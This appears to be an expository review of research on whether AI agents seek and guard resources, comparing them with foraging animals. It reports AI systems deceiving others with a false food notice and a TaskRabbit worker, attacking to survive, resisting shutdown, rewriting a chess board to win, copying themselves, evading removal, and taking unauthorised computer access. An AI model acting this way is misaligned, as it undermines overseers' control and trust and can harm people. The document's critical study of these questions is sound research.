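### If AI systems copied themselves freely

Boudry, Friederich and Hendrycks agree on one case, in which AI systems escape human control and make their own copies. Such systems would be like domestic animals that had gone feral. They would compete for computing time and money, and selection could favour the ones best at getting them. The link between selection and resources is direct here because each copy needs a machine to run on.

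Suppose one type of program obtains enough computing power to replace each copy with one new copy per round, and another obtains enough to replace each copy with an average of 1.1. If the two types start in equal numbers and nothing else limits them, the second will outnumber the first by nearly 14,000 to one after 100 rounds. Hendrycks imagines AI generations passing within minutes, so 100 rounds could pass quickly.

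Attempts to remove such programs would also select for the ones that are hardest to find. If 1,000 of a million copies are unusually good at hiding, and each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the good hiders, two sweeps leave about 100 ordinary copies and 250 good hiders. The defenders have removed almost all the copies, but the good hiders have gone from 0.1% of the population to about 70%.

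Blind selection among programs has already happened on a small scale in closed experiments. Boudry describes Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and then parasites of the parasites. Like birds that rob caches, they did well by using what others had. So even blind selection for resources may produce programs that take from others as well as programs that accumulate their own.

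For copying to lead to evolution, the copies must differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack this variation. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to do so. They describe this self-copying as a step that would allow uncontrolled evolution, not as evolution itself.

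Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear some day and supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a catastrophe. The history of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, but it comes mostly from programs that couldn't devise new attacks, so it may understate the danger from programs that can.

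### What changes when the forager is software

Even if selection and training worked identically, software would face different conditions from an animal. The table shows how the main differences affect the terms of the storing inequality, including the chances that the owner survives (s), that the item keeps (q) and that the owner finds it (r), and what the owner gives up to store it (c).

| Difference from an animal | Effect | Direction |
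|---|---|---|
| An idle program has no metabolism and can't starve | Emergency reserves are worth less | Less storing |
| Software doesn't age | s stays high for as long as people keep the system running | More storing on open-ended tasks |
| Data and money don't rot | q is close to 1 | More storing |
| Memory costs little | r is close to 1 if the agent keeps its records between tasks | More storing |
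| Data and money weigh nothing | c is lower than for body fat | More storing |
| Copies of data are cheap | A thief can take data and still leave the owner with it | Less guarding, except of secrets |
| Copies of the agent are cheap | Extra copies can use extra computing power | More acquisition |
| An operator may guarantee the supply | The background supply is large | Less storing |

With s, q and r all at 0.99, an item has to gain only about 3% in value, plus enough to cover c, whereas at 0.8 it had to almost double. Several forces that keep animals from accumulating are therefore much weaker for software. Animals that store little because food rots or fat slows them down are poor evidence that an AI agent would store little.

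A guaranteed supply can outweigh all of this. Suppose an agent has T steps for a task and can spend the first g of them gathering computing power. It starts with enough power to do m units of work per step, and each step of gathering adds b. The total work it completes is

(T − g)(m + bg)

which is highest when g = (T − m/b)/2, or when g = 0 if that number is negative. With T at 100 and b at 0.1, an agent that starts with m = 1 should gather for 45 steps and can triple its output. If the operator provides ten times as much power from the start, the agent should gather for none, because time spent gathering is time not spent working. Training on tasks with a generous supply would discourage gathering even if the agent's score always rose with more work.

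An agent can rely on the operator's guaranteed supply only if the operator supports its goal. An agent with a goal that its operator would reject might benefit from resources of its own. A program that had to pay for its own servers would again have something like a metabolism, because it would stop running when its money ran out.

Estep points out that companies already acquire money, energy and computing power for their AI systems, and protect them from theft and interference. Companies do this for their own reasons, but AI systems could come to control a large share of the world's resources this way without having a drive to gather them.

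## Do trained AI agents gather and guard resources without being told to?

Researchers have tested whether AI agents seek or guard resources themselves, beyond those that companies buy for them. Looking for apples doesn't count as instrumental acquisition if the agent earns points for eating them, because it is only collecting its reward.

### Learners in simulated foraging worlds

Some of the best-known early experiments used reinforcement learners in simple games. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples on a small grid. Each agent could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing earned no points, but the agents fired more often when apples were scarce. The same year, Julien Perolat and colleagues found that agents in larger groups, sharing a supply of apples that grew back, learned to exclude others from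 the food.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why rewarding agents only for apples could produce aggression. Suppose two agents share whatever apples grow, and each can pick at most one every two steps. Aiming and firing takes an agent 5 steps and removes its rival for 25. If one apple grows per step, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so an agent that fires gains nothing and misses 2.5 apples. If only 0.4 apples grow per step, an agent gets 0.2 per step while sharing and 0.4 while alone, so it misses 1 apple while firing and gains 5 extra while its rival is gone.

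Like the sunbirds, these agents should stop fighting when food is plentiful. But the birds also gave up territories that produced too little nectar, and the agents have no reason to do that, because agents in this kind of game don't burn energy and can't starve. Even if only 0.1 apples grow per step, firing gains 1.25 apples and loses 0.25. A finding that aggression keeps rising with scarcity may therefore depend partly on the game's lack of energy use and starvation.

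*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) studies cooperator agents, which add to a shared resource, and defector agents, which use it without contributing. Cooperators on poor patches learned to move towards a richer neighbouring patch with a probability of 0.71 and away from it with a probability of 0.08. When the researchers removed this preference from the learned policies, the cooperators stopped forming clusters.

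Nobody programmed the preference, but richer patches presumably also brought more reward, so the behavior is closer to a bird choosing a good tree than to one storing food. The result also depended on the other agents, since the measure of clustering fell from 24.7 to 7.9 when defectors were learning at the same rate.

Two other studies include something like storing. In *Does Low Spoilage Under Cold Conditions Foster Cultural Complexity* (2024), a single agent has a stock of food, some of which may spoil, and has to survive for 365 days. It can spend its time hunting or investing in other activities, and it receives a large penalty if the food runs out. Any surplus goes into the store automatically, so the agent learns how much to gather but not whether to store it. Its inputs include the time left in the year, so it could learn to finish with an empty store, as an animal should when its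 food will be useless after a known date.

*Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) varies the discount factor and the growth of wild food. Farming, like hoarding, takes work now for a later return, and wild food is a background supply, so the hoarding models predict that agents will farm more when they are patient and wild food is scarce. Agents in this simulation can't keep others away from a crop, so the 1978 model of hoarders and thieves implies that growers need some advantage over their neighbours in harvesting what they grow.

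Developers can also decide whether a surplus earns anything. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) trains agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape with predators and patches of food that temporarily run down. At each step, the reward is

R = 0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where "sign" is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. An agent with all four levels above 5, which is half the maximum, earns 0.5 per step, and it loses 0.2 for each level that falls below. Food at 6 earns exactly as much as food at the maximum.

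This goal is satiable, but the agent still has reason to keep more than the minimum because food levels fall over time and predators appear near the food. A small bird deciding how much fat to carry faces much the same problem. The researchers chose this reward to encourage the agent to keep a buffer without encouraging it to fill every level to the top.

### Language models in a world with hunger

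Language models are already trained when researchers put them in a simulated world, so these experiments test habits the models already have. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents compete for food on a grid. Each step uses 2 units of energy if the agent moves and 1 if it stays. A food source provides 50 units, reproducing takes 150, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt includes these rules and the options to share energy or kill other agents to take theirs, but it includes no instruction to survive and no other goal.

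In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still can last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it takes the other's energy. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version with one extra sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison and warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill them.

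The reported percentages and standard deviations fit six trials per model in each condition, so the table shows the number of trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Shared when told it was a game | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
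| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt. One attacking agent sent its target the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami describe these results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think models learn from human writing.

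But the rules strongly favor attacking. An attack kills the other agent and seems to carry no risk of injury, so in Hawk-Dove terms, the value of winning far exceeds the harm from fighting. An agent that cared only about its own survival should attack every time, yet five of the eight models never did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away. Even the zeros are uncertain with so few trials. The two Claude models made no attacks in 24 trials across both prompts, but their true rate could still be as high as about 12%.

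GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% when a sentence in the prompt told it that it was only playing a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this drop may show a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o was continuing whatever story the prompt suggested, and that a bare description of hunger and killing suggests a grimmer story than a game does. With six trials per prompt, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

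The results also don't support the paper's conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are among the larger models tested, and neither ever attacked.

The poison test is also hard to interpret. On a safe route, seven of the eight models obeyed in every trial, but with poison in the way, four models obeyed in only two of six trials. The models that obeyed most reliably advanced about 7 squares on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent might have refused because it valued its survival, because it could not fetch treasure once dead, or because it judged the task impossible.

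When food was plentiful, the models behaved differently. In a world with two rich patches, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped roaming once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60. Extra energy had little use at that point, so they behaved like animals with a satiable goal. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, even though moving used twice as much energy as staying put. In another experiment, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after they had the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up larger reserves first.

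All these models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in late 2026. The more lasting result is that the models differed so much under the same rules.

### Does scarcity make language-model agents more aggressive?

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a newer simulation, language-model agents scored higher for aggression (0.093) and territoriality (0.055) when food was abundant than under the other resource conditions. Moderate scarcity led to more coordination because working together became more valuable.

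This seems to contradict the 2017 experiments but may not, because scarcity can favour either defending food or giving it up, as with the sunbirds. To tell whether the agents behave as the sunbirds do, researchers would need to measure what the agents gain and lose by guarding food.

One TerraLingua agent guarded food by posting a false notice that there was little food in the south. It wrote in its reasoning that it hoped others would stay away and leave it "a clear path". This looks more like a planned subgoal than a built-in drive, because the agent worked out how a false notice would help it get food. But this is a single case, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show what produced its behaviour.

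Another TerraLingua result counts against instrumental convergence. In a setting that encouraged creativity, agents produced many artifacts, such as written notices, but neglected to find food or reproduce, and their population soon collapsed. An agent that wants to create as much as possible has good reason to eat, since it can't create after it dies, yet these agents apparently pursued creation while neglecting this obvious means to it. They may have been poor planners, in which case more capable agents would do better. Or the prompt may have led them to value the act of creating more than the total they would create.

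*The Energy Society* (2026) gives each language model agent a limited budget of tokens, the small units in which these models produce text. Agents use up tokens by thinking and acting, much as animals use up energy, and an agent that runs out stops operating. Smaller models coped unexpectedly well when resources were scarce. In a competitive setting, agents sometimes gave one another self-serving advice.

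The results are most relevant to agents that have to pay for their own computing power. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), the agents' choices also affect people. The agents can share resources, transfer them to others or exploit them in ways that harm humans, and the paper compares scarce, moderate and abundant supplies.

### When enough is not enough

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised 2026) provides the most direct test of satiable goals, using four simple tasks. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did ten runs of 100 steps on each task. After every action, the model saw the new state and its reward.

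In one task, each model had to keep a single internal level close to a target by choosing how much to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Eating too much or too little lowered the reward. Both models largely succeeded, and they could wait when the level was too high.

They often failed when there were two such levels to control, even though the two were independent. In one run, GPT-4o-mini did well for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much for the second level, which finished 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it began raising its consumption for one level by 5 units at almost every step, from 15 to eventually 325. That level finished nearly 11,000 units above its target, while the other stayed within a few units of its own.

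Another task had two goals that could never be fully met, but each extra unit gathered for a goal earned less than the one before. The model could gather 10 units per step, so it would earn the most by dividing them between the goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them for a few steps and then put all 10 into the first goal for almost the entire run. It finished with 1,076 units for that goal and 154 for the other. If the reward for each goal rose with the logarithm of its total, another unit for the neglected goal would have earned about seven times as much as another for the favoured one. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but some runs still failed.

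It is unclear how often this happens. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe three runs, out of ten on one task, in which GPT-4o-mini greatly overshot a target, but they don't report an overall failure rate. In a post about the same work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add that some runs succeeded to the end, and that models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail. They prefer to examine individual runs because averages hide failures that start at different times and can favour either goal. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs.

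Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of a runaway optimiser, a system that maximises one quantity without limit. The two are similar, but the overeating can't be instrumental resource acquisition, because it reduced the reward and served no further goal. It is more like a coal tit hiding bitter peanuts when good ones are available.

One explanation suggested in the paper is that the models were copying their own recent actions. A model that has just chosen 15, 20 and 25 may choose 30 because that continues the pattern. The fourth task supports this idea. In that task, potatoes grew back faster when more were left in the ground, and GPT-4o-mini harvested too few. With the stock at its maximum of 20, it kept repeating the sequence 2, 3, 4. A habit of repeating patterns could explain why the same model took too little in this task and far too much in another, whereas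 a general urge to maximise would not.

Researchers could test this by hiding the history of earlier actions, which the model didn't need for these tasks. If the overeating stopped, the likely cause would be that the model was copying its earlier actions. Other explanations include a tendency to maximise when uncertain, and training that adds up goals in a way that lets the model neglect one of them. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle such simple tasks better. A test of only ten steps would have missed most of these failures, so short tests are a poor way to check whether an agent will stop when it has enough.

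### Does training on reward increase the tendency?

If reinforcement learning encourages agents to seek resources and power, the tendency should grow as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding.

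Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each task describes a situation and asks the model how it would respond. Another model, GPT-4o, then scores the response for instrumental behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. The "instrumental rate" is the share of responses that score 0.5 or above. As a check, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses.

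| Stage of training | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early and then fell to less than half its starting level. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last stages. They suggest that training a model by checking its answers to mathematics and coding problems gives it little incentive to gather resources or protect itself.

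The fall is better established than the peak. The rate at step 200 is the highest of 16 measurements, and the copies on either side of it scored 34.2% and 38.2%, so some of the peak is probably due to chance. The judges also disagreed most at step 200. They agreed only 55% of the time, and two judges that each said yes to 46% of responses at random would agree about 50% of the time.

The length limit may also have affected the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at 1,024 units, probably tokens, and reasoning models often write more than that before they answer. If later copies reasoned longer, the judges may have seen fewer finished plans.

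InstrumentalEval also provides little direct evidence about resource gathering. Its six categories are avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. None is gathering resources, though hacking and copying could help an agent do so. The benchmark scores what a model writes about a situation, not what it does over a long task. Some prompts also invite the behaviour being tested. One asks a model organising a climate conference how it would handle sceptics, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice".

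### The lesson from talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want, is repeating the mistakes of research on ape language. Their criticisms also cover studies of power-seeking.

In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees and gorillas to use signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 of them and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he systematically recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

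Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. A well-known example is the report that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived them into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The TerraLingua agent's false notice is similar evidence, because one case can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

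They also object to missing comparisons and overly broad definitions. One study looked for attempts to cheat at chess by changing the record of the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones.

A menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between the two. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some shutdown experiments have the same structure, because the model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be switched off. This is a fair criticism of what such experiments show about motives, but an agent that wavers over shutdown may still keep running when people need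 it to stop.

Their complaint about unclear theories applies well to the Sugarscape experiment. Masumori and Ikegami treat attacking, sharing, reproducing and avoiding poison all as signs of survival-oriented behaviour, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against a survival instinct. Brea and colleagues set a better example by using simulated jays to show how much a learner could do without planning. A similar test for language models would compare an agent's behaviour with what it writes when asked to continue a story about someone else in the same situation.

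Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future systems. They concede that the comparison with apes fails in one important way, because AI abilities are growing quickly. They also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the danger is so serious. They are right about how to decide what is true, but a developer can still reasonably limit an agent's access before anyone has established how often the agent would misuse it.

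### Better tests and real incidents

Some newer studies answer parts of this critique. Alparslan and colleagues kept the tasks and scoring the same and changed only the stage of training. They also checked whether menacing prompts could explain their result. When they removed the pattern in the scores that distinguished harmful prompts from neutral ones, the fall from the first stage to the last did not change. Masumori and Ikegami's game sentence was also a useful comparison, but they needed far more trials.

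*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests agents under more ordinary conditions, using realistic, low-stakes computer tasks. Each task has an official way to complete it and a shortcut that breaks the usual procedure. The shortcut can help an agent preserve its options, keep running, secure resources or finish the task under pressure. The researchers used eight versions of the tasks to vary whether the rules allowed the shortcut and how useful it was. They scored most results with fixed rules instead of another model's opinion.

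Because the shortcut is more useful in some cases than in others, this design can help distinguish a planned subgoal from a habit, as the bitter peanuts did for coal tits.

Agents behaved instrumentally in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. That figure combines several behaviours, so it isn't a rate of resource gathering. Even a rate this low would add up over many tasks. An agent with a 5.1% chance of behaving this way on each task would have a 93% chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent tasks.

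In real incidents during 2026, agents also took computer access that nobody had given them. The independent evaluator METR investigated one of these incidents in August.
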